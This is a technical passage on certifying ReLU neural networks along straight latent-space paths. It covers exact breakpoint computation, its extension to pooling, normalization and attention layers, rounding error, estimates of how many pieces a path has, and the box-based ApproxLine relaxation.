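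The affine step maps Q to (−1, 4) and R to (2, −2). The first coordinate changes sign at α = 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3 and the second at α = −4/(−2 − 4) = 2/3. The network is therefore affine on each of three pieces, which meet at ages 23⅓ and 26⅔.

Now add a second layer, y = ReLU(z₂ − z₁ − 1). The last column of the table gives the input to this ReLU.

| α | Age | Income ($1,000) | z₁ | z₂ | z₂ − z₁ − 1 |
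|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 | 0 | −3 |

The sign changes only on the middle piece, where the value falls from 1 to −2. This piece starts at α = 1/3 and has length 1/3, and the value reaches zero a third of the way along it, so the new breakpoint is at α = 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. We can check this directly. On this piece z₁ = 3α − 1 and z₂ = 4 − 6α, so z₂ − z₁ − 1 = 4 − 9α, which is zero at α = 4/9.

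The path now has four pieces. The output y falls from 3 to 1 on the first, falls from 1 to 0 on the second, and stays at 0 on the last two. The breakpoint at 2/3 has no effect on y, so the shortest list omits it and has three pieces. The breakpoint at 1/3 has to stay because y is 1 there, while interpolating between the neighbouring outputs, 3 and 0, would give 0.75. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) accounts for lost breakpoints in its estimates of piece counts by calculating how likely a breakpoint from an inner layer is to remain a breakpoint in the output. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, superfluous points are uncommon in real networks because the layers have so many dimensions.

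### Reading off decisions

Once the partition is known, a yes-or-no property is easy to check. Suppose the set Y of acceptable outputs is defined by linear inequalities, such as "the score for 'bald' is positive", so that Y is convex. The network maps each piece of the partition to a straight segment, which lies in Y whenever both its ends do. Checking the finitely many endpoints of the pieces therefore covers every image on the path, as Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) point out in *SyReNN* for a tool that extends ExactLine.

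To find the share of the path on which the property holds, solve each inequality on each piece. Take the one-layer loan network and suppose the lender wants the two outputs to add up to at least 1.5. The sum z₁ + z₂ is

- 4 − 6α on the first piece, which never falls below 2,
- 3 − 3α on the second, which is at least 1.5 up to α = 1/2,
- 3α − 1 on the third, which is at least 1.5 from α = 5/6 onward.

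The requirement holds on two separate stretches with a total length of 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

When a property requires several inequalities, each inequality holds on a single (possibly empty) interval of a piece, and the property holds where all these intervals overlap. For example, a classifier that picks the class with the highest score predicts class c where c's score exceeds each of the others. If z₁ and z₂ were class scores, the predicted class would change where 3α − 1 = 4 − 6α, at α = 5/9.

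Checking only the ends fails for properties of the form "class b never wins". Suppose that along one piece, with t running from 0 to 1, classes a, b and c have the scores 1 − t, 0.6 and t. Class a wins at one end and c at the other, but b wins for t between 0.4 and 0.6. The outputs where b does not win form a non-convex set, so one has to compute where the scores cross inside the piece. Checking only the ends can miss a narrow band of unwanted advice from an aircraft network in the same way.

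### Max pooling and other piecewise-linear layers

Max pooling makes the same comparison inside the network. It is linear as long as the same entry of each window stays largest. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe their algorithm as following the line from one end. If m is the largest entry at the current position, entry i draws level with it at

α = (Qᵢ − Qₘ) / ((Rₘ − Qₘ) − (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)).

The algorithm takes the smallest such α beyond the current position, adds a breakpoint there, records i as the new largest entry, and repeats until no other entry overtakes the largest one. In a window of s entries, the largest entry changes at most s − 1 times along a straight segment, because an entry that stops being the largest never becomes the largest again.

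Sotoudeh and Thakur's printed pseudocode has two flaws. First, it has Rᵢ − Qᵢ where their derivation has Rₘ − Qₘ. Second, if two entries in the window reach the maximum at the same α, it switches to the one with the lower index even if the other rises faster, which can put the next breakpoint in the wrong place. For example, if the entries are 1, 0.5 + α, 2α and 5α − 2.4, the first three meet at α = 0.5, after which 2α is the largest until 5α − 2.4 overtakes it at 0.8. The pseudocode switches to 0.5 + α instead and puts the next breakpoint at 0.725. Exact ties are presumably rare in trained networks, but choosing the fastest-rising entry avoids this error with little extra computation.

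If a ReLU layer is next to the pooling layer, the algorithm can skip changes in which input is largest while the maximum is negative, because the ReLU maps negative values to zero. Pooling is the slow part on very large networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur report run times of over an hour on ImageNet networks, which they attribute to huge max-pooling layers.

There is also a general rule for any layer whose linear regions have flat boundaries. List the hyperplanes N·x = b that contain the boundaries. Wherever Q and R lie on opposite sides of one, add a breakpoint at

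α = (b − N·Q) / (N·(R − Q)).

Each resulting piece lies on one side of every hyperplane, so it lies inside a single linear region. For ReLU, the hyperplanes are xᵢ = 0, and the rule gives the earlier formula. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of zeroing them, has the same hyperplanes. Hard tanh, which cuts values off at −1 and 1, has two hyperplanes per neuron.

The rule never misses a necessary point, but it can add unnecessary ones. For a three-by-three pooling window, it tests 36 hyperplanes, one for each pair of entries, and most crossings are between entries that are not the largest. Tracking the largest entry along the line instead adds at most eight points.

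The partition can still be computed exactly when the network has skip connections, which add an earlier layer's activations to a later layer's. The program must keep the earlier activations and interpolate them too whenever it inserts a breakpoint. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds the region for any given pattern of active and inactive neurons, and runs through all patterns to find every region. On a line, the program needs only the patterns that occur along it, and it finds them in order.

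### Layers that bend segments into curves

Exactness ends at the first layer that turns a straight segment into a curve.

| Layer | Effect on a segment |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, convolution, average pooling, batch normalization at inference | stays straight |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, hard tanh, max pooling | bends at finitely many points |
| Sigmoid, tanh, GELU | becomes a curve |
| Layer normalization, RMS normalization | becomes a curve |
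| Attention | becomes a curve |

Batch normalization is in the first row because a trained network uses stored values for the mean μ and variance σ². The layer computes γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where only x varies, so it can be merged into the neighbouring affine layer. During training it computes μ and σ² from the current batch, so the network has to be in inference mode when it is exported.

A sigmoid at the end of a detector is harmless too. Its output exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive, so one can remove it and compare the raw score with zero. One can also remove a final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, because it doesn't change which score is highest.

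Latent paths pose a problem because a nonlinear layer can sit between the generator and the classifier. As Yuan and colleagues note, image generators often end in a sigmoid or tanh to bring pixel values into the permitted range. The classifier comes after that layer, so one cannot remove it. Suppose that along one piece the tanh inputs for two pixels rise from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 1, and that the classifier computes x₂ − 0.75x₁ + 0.1 from the resulting pixels. The score is 0.10 at one end and about 0.11 at the other. If the images formed a straight segment, the score would be positive throughout. But at the midpoint the pixels are tanh 2 ≈ 0.96 and tanh 0.5 ≈ 0.46, and the score is about −0.16. Checking only the ends of each piece, as ExactLine does, would therefore certify a false property on such a network.

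Yuan and colleagues replace the last layer with ReLU(−ReLU(x) + 1), which is piecewise linear and stays between 0 and 1. Because this function decreases as x increases, adding it to an already trained generator would swap light and dark, though a generator trained with it can learn to compensate. ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) has the same range but increases with x. With either function, the modified generator produces different images from the original, and the certificate applies only to the modified generator.

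Keeping the tanh requires bounding how far its curve deviates from a straight line. Over an interval of width h, tanh differs from the chord between its end values by at most about 0.096h² (an eighth of h² times the largest second derivative). If the input rises by 4 over a piece, this bound is 1.5, which is too large to be useful. Cutting the piece into 16 equal parts reduces it to 0.006. Each part is then a segment surrounded by a small box of possible errors. This set is thin but has as many dimensions as there are pixels, so ExactLine can't process it and a relaxation is needed. Sotoudeh and Thakur named safe linear bounds for tanh as future work in 2019.

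*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) replaces the chord with a polynomial. Given a function g and an interval of inputs, its method returns a polynomial q and a radius r such that g and q differ by at most r on the interval. It then substitutes the existing description of the neuron's input into q and adds r to a running error term. On a latent path, α is the only variable, so a polynomial in α and an error radius could describe each neuron. The polynomial's degree would grow with every layer, but the method includes a step that reduces it.

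Existing methods for certifying integrals of smooth networks work in one dimension. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) bounds the network on each cell of a partition, refines the partition adaptively, and proves that the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks geometrically. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) integrates tanh layers over short cells using a formula with an explicit error bound. Attribute consistency is also an integral, but of a function that jumps between 0 and 1, so the fast error bounds for smooth functions don't apply directly. One could still refine the partition adaptively by bounding the score on each interval of the path, keeping the intervals where its sign is certain, and halving the others.

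Normalization layers that compute their statistics from the current input complicate the partition less than they seem to. RMS normalization divides a vector by the root mean square of its d entries. Every nonzero output therefore has squared norm d, a fact that *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) uses in a proof. These outputs lie on a sphere, so a segment becomes an arc unless it lies on a line through the origin. If the next affine layer has weights w and bias b, the ReLU input is √d·(w·x)/‖x‖ + b. Setting this to zero and squaring gives a quadratic equation in α, so the first breakpoints after such a layer still have a formula, though squaring can introduce false solutions that must be discarded. The equations for later layers no longer have this simple form.

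Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which is an affine step. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same identity to show that output k differs from its bias by at most |γₖ|√(d − 1), where γₖ is the learned scale. This bound holds for every input, so it is sound but usually loose for a short stretch of path.

Attention is harder. It computes scores as dot products of vectors that both depend on the input, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average other vectors. If both vectors in each dot product are affine in α, the scores are quadratic in α and the weights are ratios of exponentials of quadratics. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to these dot products and the softmax.

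*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes the exact minimum of any weighted sum of softmax outputs, given a range for each of the K scores. It sorts the coefficients and checks K + 1 candidates. No sound method that uses only these ranges can give a better bound. But the ranges don't capture that all the scores on a path depend on the same α, so the bound can be loose there. Cutting the path into shorter pieces narrows the ranges and tightens the bound.

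General branch-and-bound can be used for a path through a complete network of this kind. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends it to sigmoid, tanh, GELU and vision transformers. The method looks up a good precomputed point at which to split a neuron's range, rather than always splitting at zero. It is part of α,β-CROWN and accepts general input regions, so it gains no special advantage when the region is a line.

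### Rounding and the word "exact"

ExactLine is exact in real arithmetic, but its implementation uses floating-point numbers. Sotoudeh and Thakur argue that the resulting errors are easy to interpret, since each one just shifts a breakpoint, and that in practice they are small and unlikely to matter.

A rough calculation supports this for the breakpoints. Suppose rounding shifts a ReLU input by 10⁻⁶. If the input changes by 1 over the piece, the breakpoint moves by about a millionth of the piece's length. If it changes by only 0.0001, the breakpoint moves by 1%. Even then, the ReLU input is no larger than about 10⁻⁶ between the true and computed breakpoints, so treating the neuron as active when it is inactive changes its output by no more than that.

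Decisions are more sensitive to error. If a detector score stays close to zero over a long stretch of the path, a tiny error can give it the wrong sign there, and the computed share of the path will be wrong by the length of that stretch. A certificate should therefore state which side of the threshold the score is on and how far from the threshold it stays.

Sotoudeh and Thakur propose two ways to get a perfectly precise answer in the description of their SyReNN tool. The first is to compute with fractions of unlimited precision. Floating-point weights are fractions, and the algorithm only adds, multiplies and divides, so every breakpoint is a fraction too, although its numerator and denominator get longer from layer to layer. The second is to run the fast version first and confirm the result with high-precision numbers. This check has to correct rounded breakpoints or bound the error they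 cause, because otherwise a neuron can appear to change sign within a piece. In the loan example, the breakpoint 1/3 has no finite binary expansion, so the stored value is slightly off and the neuron starts the next piece with a tiny value that may have the wrong sign.

Even a perfect computation leaves a gap between the ideal network and the deployed one. Szász and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the order of additions, which depends on the hardware and may vary between runs. They built malicious networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the operations, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this. Rounding can also distort ordinary layers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in real arithmetic but does in 32-bit arithmetic.

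Rounding also affects the inputs on a latent path. A computer that evaluates e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) rounds each of the latent code's 32 or 64 entries separately, so nearly every code it produces lies slightly off the segment that ExactLine analyzed.

To transfer the certificate, one bounds the total error and compares it with the margin. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalizes neural networks in the proof language Lean, has theorem templates for such bounds. They add up the errors from approximating the function, storing the parameters imprecisely and rounding during execution, provided that no value overflows. Where the detector's score exceeds the resulting bound, the deployed network gives the same answer as the ideal one. A short stretch always remains undecided near each point where the score crosses zero.

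### Memory

The algorithm stores a complete activation vector for every point in the chain. With 10,000 points and a layer of 30,000 neurons, that takes 1.2 gigabytes in single precision, and the program must hold the layer's inputs and outputs at the same time. Sotoudeh and Thakur often needed hundreds of gigabytes of memory for ImageNet-sized networks. The exact mode of Mirman and colleagues frequently ran out of memory on face images when run on a 12-gigabyte graphics card.

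Subdividing the path solves this. The pieces between α = 0 and 0.5 don't depend on those between 0.5 and 1, so the program can take the first half through all the layers, save only the path positions and final scores, and discard the rest before starting on the second half. A half that is still too large can be split again. The added cut points are at worst unnecessary breakpoints, so the result remains exact. SyReNN automates this by monitoring its memory use and pausing work on parts of the line until memory is free.

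However, subdivision does not change the number of pieces, and the running time grows with that number. The number of pieces depends on the network and the path's length, and a decoder followed by a detector can produce too many to process one by one.

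## Estimating how many pieces a path will have

The exact method needs more computation as the number of pieces grows, so it helps to estimate that number before starting. The layer widths give a strict upper bound, but for most networks it is too high by many orders of magnitude. Probability theory and measurements on trained networks give much lower figures.

### The worst case

Since each neuron's input changes sign at most once along a straight segment, a layer of d ReLUs cuts the segment into at most d + 1 parts. The next layer can cut each of those parts into d + 1 again. After l layers there are at most

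(d + 1)^l

pieces. If the widths differ, the bound is the product of (width + 1) over all ReLU layers, which *Expressivity Saturation* proves for fully connected networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur state the same growth rate as O(d^l).

The bound on the number of pieces is polynomial in width and exponential in depth. With 300 neurons in a single layer, a path has at most 301 pieces. For the same number of neurons, the bound is about a million with three layers of 100 and about 10³¹ with thirty layers of ten.

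For the face networks of Mirman and colleagues, the bound is too large to be useful. The decoder and attribute detector together have five ReLU layers, with 400, 8,192, 65,536, 16,384 and 8,192 neurons. (The paper lists 2,048 for the second layer, but its total of 74,128 neurons for the decoder requires 8,192.) Multiplying these sizes gives a bound of about 3 × 10¹⁹ pieces, which would take a computer about 900 years to process at a billion pieces per second.

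### A network that doubles its pieces at every layer

Exponential growth does occur in specially built networks. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave a short example based on the function

m(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2).

Between 0 and 1, the graph of m is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0. (Telgarsky wraps another ReLU around it to make it zero elsewhere, which changes nothing on this interval.) A second copy of m then takes this output as its input. Each side of the tent covers all values from 0 to 1, so it crosses 1/2 once, and the second copy bends it there. The two pieces become four, and each further copy doubles the number. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs and produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 ReLUs in a single layer could produce at most 21. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the difference to the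 deep network's repeated use of the same small transformation.

For ten layers of two ReLUs, the general bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pieces. The tent network has fewer because one ReLU in each layer, ReLU(x), never switches for x between 0 and 1. Counting only the ReLUs that do switch lowers the bound to (1 + 1)¹⁰ = 1,024, which is exactly the number of pieces the network has.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network built this way, and most of the pieces disappeared. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Local large deviations for linear-region growth in random piecewise-linear networks*, analyzed a milder kind of noise, in which every layer is a tent with random slopes near 2 and a peak no higher than 1. A piece splits only if its values range across the position of the next peak.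 Lower peaks shorten these ranges, so some pieces don't split. Özkan and Hirsch prove that the number of pieces still grows by a factor per layer that can be made as close to 2 as desired by making the noise small enough.

Exponential growth in the number of pieces doesn't require perfectly tuned weights, but it does require steep slopes. If both slopes are 1.9 in every layer, the peak is at 0.95, and following the ranges by hand gives 838 pieces after ten layers. If both slopes are 1, the peak is at 0.5 and no later layer bends the path, so it keeps two pieces at any depth. After k copies of the original tent, the output has a slope of 2^k or −2^k everywhere.

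### The average case

Hanin and Rolnick showed that, for randomly initialized networks, the expected number of pieces on a fixed segment is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the total number of neurons. Adding layers increases this number only by adding neurons.

The argument looks at one neuron at a time. Let z(x) be the neuron's input before the bias, at position x along the segment. The neuron switches wherever z(x) equals some level b, which the bias sets. If z moves up and down by a total distance V over the segment, then the number of crossings, summed over all possible levels b, is V. A random level with probability density at most C_bias therefore has at most C_bias · V crossings on average. If the average steepness of z is at most C_grad, then V is on average at most C_grad times the segment's length, so

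expected switches per neuron ≤ C_bias · C_grad · length.

Adding this up over all neurons gives a bound that is linear in their number.

The theorem assumes that the network is fully connected, that its weights have a joint probability density, and that its biases have a joint density conditional on the weights. The linear bound also requires the biases to be independent of the weights, and C_bias and C_grad to be finite. Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound on C_grad for the usual initialization, in which each weight has a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs. The bound has the form C·exp(C·Σ1/nⱼ), where nⱼ is the width of layer j, so it stays moderate when the layers are wide compared with the depth. The tent network differs because its slope doubles at every layer, so no fixed C_grad covers all depths.

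Training violates the independence assumption because it adjusts weights and biases together. Hanin and Rolnick think it is reasonable to expect densities to exist during training too, but they don't prove that the count stays linear.

### A formula for untrained networks

The constants in that bound are too loose to estimate the number of pieces. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the biases have a standard deviation of 0.001, so their density peaks at about 400, yet the measured count is close to one piece per neuron on an entire line. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* later proved that in random networks with one input, the average number of breakpoints per neuron on the entire line approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

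A latent path is only part of a line. Özkan and Hirsch derived a formula for this case in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026). For a layer with n neurons, the expected number of switches is about

(n/π) · [arctan(s₁/h) − arctan(s₀/h)].

Here s₀ and s₁ are the positions of the two endpoints along the line, measured from the line's closest point to the origin, and h is the distance from the line to the origin, increased to account for the biases. The formula is exact for the first layer and becomes accurate for later layers as they get wider. For three layers of 64 neurons on a test interval, it predicts 69.06 pieces, and simulated networks averaged 68.72.

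If the biases are negligible, the bracket is simply the angle θ between the two codes, seen from the origin. For the first layer this is easy to check: a neuron switches when its random plane through the origin passes between the codes, which happens with probability θ/180°. Applying the same share to all 98,704 ReLUs of the face networks gives a rough prediction:

| Angle between the codes | Share of neurons that switch | Predicted breakpoints |
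|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1/18 | 5,500 |
| 30° | 1/6 | 16,500 |
| 60° | 1/3 | 32,900 |
| 90° | 1/2 | 49,400 |

The table is only a starting point because the face networks are convolutional and trained, but it is more informative than the figure of 3 × 10¹⁹. It also shows why certifying a path between two similar codes takes less computation than certifying one between two independent codes.

### What training changes

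Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST handwritten digits and counted the exact number of pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. The count fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and always stayed near the number of neurons. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) found the same pattern over 100 epochs for networks with three layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

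Trained networks also seem unable to use most of their theoretical capacity. *Expressivity Saturation* trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce one-dimensional functions with a known number of pieces. Five neurons might be enough for 16 pieces according to the upper bound, but the smallest network that learned the function had 144 neurons. No network learned the functions with 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 neurons.

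An average over many lines can hide large differences between them. Özkan and Hirsch trained small classifiers to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements per case, and counted switches on the same segments before and after training. With two layers of 64 neurons, the results were:

| Segment between | Change in switches |
|---|---|
| two malignant cases | −24.1% |
| two benign cases | −22.5% |
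| a malignant and a benign case | +18.6% |
| two random points | −4.3% |

The three changes on real data went in the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and random start. When a third layer was added, the effect grew with depth. On paths between malignant cases, switches fell by 7.7% in the first layer and by 48.5% in the third. The experiment covers only one dataset and small classifiers, but it suggests that a path where the detector's answer changes tends to have more pieces than one where it stays the same.

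In the same experiment, nearly every switch also changed the slope of the output. The number of switches matched the number of detected slope changes in 159,094 of 159,100 measurements, and the other six involved slope changes too small for the test to detect. This supports Sotoudeh and Thakur's remark that their algorithm rarely produces unnecessary breakpoints.

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted pieces on much larger networks, three convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Along lines from an all-black image to a test image, the averages were:

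| Network | Average number of pieces |
|---|---|
| convsmall | 2,583 |
| convmedium | 3,579 |
| convbig | 14,065 |

The averages leave out some outlying images, and the lines are unusual in that moving along one changes only the brightness of a fixed picture. Even so, there are few enough pieces for exact analysis, and the program often finished within seconds on networks with over 60,000 neurons. Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute this to most neurons keeping the same sign along the whole line.

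### Piece counts and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. According to the "linear explanation" of Goodfellow and colleagues, such examples exist because networks are too close to linear. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, then moving every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if ε is 0.01 and the average absolute weight is 0.1, the score changes by about 3, although no single pixel changes noticeably. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) creates adversarial examples this way, using the gradient at the original image as the weights.

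In its strict form, the explanation assumes that the original image and the adversarial one lie in the same affine region. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this by computing the partition of the line between the two images. They found many pieces, whereas the assumption implies only one. They also compared the number of pieces per unit length in the adversarial direction with the number in a random direction. On one of their two image datasets, the median ratio of adversarial to random was 1.36 for normally trained networks, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76. The adversarial direction therefore usually has more pieces per unit length than a random one.

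The extra bends may come partly from crossing a class boundary. All the adversarial lines end in a different class, but a random change of the same size usually doesn't change the class. In the tumour experiment, training added switches on lines between classes.

The strict form is false for these networks. A weaker form would allow many pieces as long as the gradient stays about the same from one to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested this by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece of the line, weighted by the piece's length. They found an average error of more than 250%. For comparison, a gradient that was zero on every piece would give an error of only 100%.

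This is strong evidence that the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the network nearby. It doesn't show whether small changes adding up explain the attack's success, because that depends only on the part of the gradient along the line. Suppose the gradient starts as g and later becomes g + r, where r is perpendicular to the line and 2.5 times as long as g. The error is then 250%, yet the score changes along the line at exactly the predicted rate. A few images with very small initial gradients could also inflate the average error. A more direct test would compare the score change predicted by the initial gradient with the actual change between the two images.

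Robust training reduces the number of pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined two methods, PGD, which trains a network on adversarial examples, and DiffAI, which trains it to have good provable bounds. The resulting networks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input. With DiffAI, the median ratio between adversarial and random directions also fell to 0.98. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes related work in which the number of regions dropped suddenly late in training, at the same time as robustness improved. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that it is still unclear whether fewer pieces cause robustness or the reverse. Either way, exact certification is likely to take less computation for a robustly trained detector.

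### Why decoders have more pieces than classifiers

On a single affine piece, a decoder can only fade one image into another. For example, suppose a bright dot, one pixel wide, should move across a row of 64 pixels. With one piece, the dot on the left fades out while a second dot fades in on the right, producing a double exposure. The decoder needs 63 pieces to keep a single dot moving from each pixel to the next. A detector that reports whether the image contains a dot needs only one piece, because its answer should stay the same throughout.

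Mirman and colleagues' term "generative resolution" reflects the idea that the number of pieces limits how many separate images the decoder can pass through without just blending the first and last. They offer the term as an intuition, not a measure of quality. A decoder can have thousands of breakpoints that hardly bend the path, so a high count does not guarantee a smooth or realistic turn of the head.

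The number of pieces also depends on network size. The decoder has three times as many neurons as the detector, and the detector must process every piece the decoder creates. In the worst case the two networks' piece counts multiply, but they roughly add if the average-case results carry over to trained decoders.

### Checking the estimate and the memory it implies

For a particular pair of trained networks, a small trial run gives a better estimate than any formula. The trial run computes the exact partitions of 20 random stretches of the path, each a thousandth of its length, and multiplies the total number of breakpoints by 50. This shortcut is possible because the path is one-dimensional. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting the regions over the whole input space is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all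 solutions to a logic puzzle. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number is NP-hard under most definitions of a region.

The estimate also gives the memory needed to process the whole path at once. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so at 4 bytes per value, 100,000 endpoints take about 4.9 gigabytes at that layer.

The widest layer determines peak memory use. In the face decoder, that layer has 65,536 neurons, so the same 100,000 endpoints would take 26 gigabytes. For two codes at 90°, the angle formula predicts about 37,000 breakpoints by the end of that layer. Storing them would take 9.7 gigabytes, leaving little room for anything else on the 12-gigabyte card that Mirman and colleagues used.

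## Replacing pieces with boxes when the partition is too large

Processing a path in parts saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of pieces. ApproxLine, the method of Mirman and colleagues, reduces it by replacing runs of short segments with boxes, while keeping most of the path as exact line segments. A box needs no more memory than a segment, since its lower and upper bounds contain as many numbers as a segment's two endpoints. Unlike a segment, a box never splits in a later layer.

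The deterministic version tries to prove that a property holds at every point of the path. A probabilistic version also gives each segment and box a weight to bound the share of the path on which the property holds.

### Segments, boxes and two ways to relax them

Before each layer, the state is a list of segments and boxes, and it represents the union of all of them. The program passes each item through the layer separately:

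```
state ← [segment from e₁ to e₂]
for each layer L, in order:
    if L is convolutional:
        state ← relax(state)
    next ← empty list
    for each item in state:
        if item is a segment:
            cut it so that L is affine on each part
            add each part to next, with L applied to its ends
        else:
            add to next the box that interval arithmetic computes for L
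    state ← next
return state
```

The segments go through the same steps as in ExactLine. The new part is `relax`, which uses two operators:

- The **bounding box operator** replaces a segment from c to d with the smallest box around it, whose bounds in coordinate l are min(c_l, d_l) and max(c_l, d_l).
- The **merge operator** replaces several boxes with the smallest box that contains them all.

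For the two-pixel decoder from the first section, the choice of operator determines whether the proof succeeds. With the path's two segments in separate boxes, interval arithmetic still proves g ≥ 0.25. Merging the two boxes gives the whole unit square, where g can be 0, so the proof fails.

A union of boxes need not be convex, so ApproxLine can avoid the double exposure that makes other verifiers fail. Each box is still convex and contains the pixel-wise average of the first and last images in its run. If those images show a head at nearly the same angle, their average is a slightly blurred head, and including it does little harm.

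### Soundness, layer by layer

Let Aᵢ be the union of all items before layer Lᵢ, and Aᵢ′ the union after relaxation. Without relaxation, Aᵢ′ = Aᵢ. We need to show that each Aᵢ contains every activation vector the path produces at that point. This holds at the start because A₀ is the path itself. Suppose it holds before layer Lᵢ.

1. Relaxation only adds points. Coordinate l of a point on the segment from c to d lies between c_l and d_l, so the bounding box contains the segment. A merged box contains the boxes it replaces. Hence Aᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ′.
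2. Lᵢ is affine on each part of a cut segment, so connecting the images of the part's two ends gives exactly the image of the part.
3. Interval arithmetic gives a box that contains Lᵢ(x) for every x in the old box.

Steps 2 and 3 give Lᵢ[Aᵢ′] ⊆ Aᵢ₊₁, and combining this with step 1 gives Lᵢ[Aᵢ] ⊆ Aᵢ₊₁. So the claim also holds before the next layer, and by induction the final set contains every output on the path. If that set lies inside the set Y of acceptable outputs, the property is true.

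The final check is simple when linear inequalities define Y. A segment satisfies an inequality if both its ends do. Every point in a box with centre c and radii r satisfies w·y > b exactly when w·c − |w|·r > b.

The soundness proof holds regardless of which segments the program relaxes or when, so the reviewer of a certificate only has to check the two operators and the layer rules. A poor choice can only make the program fail to prove a true property.

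The paper's printed pseudocode contains mistakes in a layer rule. It tests the sign of the bias instead of the sign of the segment's second endpoint, and it never applies ReLU to the endpoints of the cut segments. A program that followed it literally would be unsound, because it would pass negative activations to the next layer.

ExactLine and interval arithmetic are the two extremes of the method. Without relaxation, every item remains a segment and the result is the exact partition. If the program puts the initial path in a box, every later step is plain interval arithmetic. For codes with 32 entries, this box contains every code whose entries each lie between the corresponding entries of the two faces' codes. The path is one diagonal of the box, and most of the other codes in the box mix the two faces in ways that no point on the path does.

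Boxes also help with a tanh layer between the decoder and the detector, which bends segments into curves that ExactLine cannot represent. Tanh is increasing, so applying it to a box's lower and upper bounds gives a sound new box. In the earlier tanh example, where checking only the ends would certify a false property, the score's true minimum is about −0.23. A box gives a lower bound of −0.65, which is loose but avoids the false certificate. However, the whole path then goes through the detector as boxes, so the boxes have to start out very small.

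### Choosing which segments to relax

Mirman and colleagues apply a heuristic before each convolutional layer. In their face networks that means four times, twice in the decoder and twice in the attribute detector. The heuristic has two parameters, a relaxation percentage p between 0 and 1 and a clustering parameter k, and it treats every chain of connected segments separately:

1. If the chain has 1,000 nodes or fewer, leave it alone. Otherwise, let t be the number of nodes, and find the length below which a fraction p of the chain's segments fall.
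2. Go along the chain, putting each segment in its bounding box. Stop at the end of the chain, when the number of endpoints visited exceeds t/k, or on reaching a segment longer than the length from step 1.
3. Merge all the boxes from this pass into one.
4. Skip the next segment, which stays exact, and return to step 2 with the rest of the chain.

If a pass stops at a long segment, step 4 skips that segment. Without the skip, every later pass would stop there too. If a pass stops because of the limit t/k, the skip leaves one short segment exact between two boxes.

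The parameter p controls how many segments the heuristic may relax, and k controls how large the groups can get. Consider a chain of 10,000 nodes with k = 100. When p = 1, no segment is too long to relax, so each pass covers about 100 segments, and the chain becomes about 100 boxes separated by about 100 exact segments. When p = 0.02, the usual starting value in the paper, at most about 200 of the 9,999 segments can go into boxes, so the analysis stays nearly exact.

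With such a small p, the memory saving may be tiny. If neighbouring segments share their common endpoint in memory, a box in the middle of a chain removes the nodes inside its run and adds two vectors, so it saves space immediately only if it replaces at least four segments. A box around a single short segment takes up extra space, though it may save space later because it will not split.

If the 200 short segments are scattered along the chain, boxing them leaves roughly 200 fragments of about 50 nodes each. The heuristic then skips these fragments until one of them exceeds the 1,000-node threshold, even if together they contain far more nodes than fit in memory. A threshold on the total number of nodes would avoid this.

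After creating the boxes, the pseudocode further reduces the number of pieces by deleting every segment that lies entirely inside one of them, including segments from other parts of the path. In the deterministic version this loses no precision, since the box already covers everything the deleted segment could produce in later layers. In the probabilistic version it can loosen the bounds, because the segment's weight moves to the box and its exact position is lost.

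### The paper's example

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the method on a decoder whose images have two pixels. The path through the decoder is the chain

(1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2),

where the first point comes from the original photograph and the last from its mirror image. A small classifier applies ReLU to both coordinates and then computes

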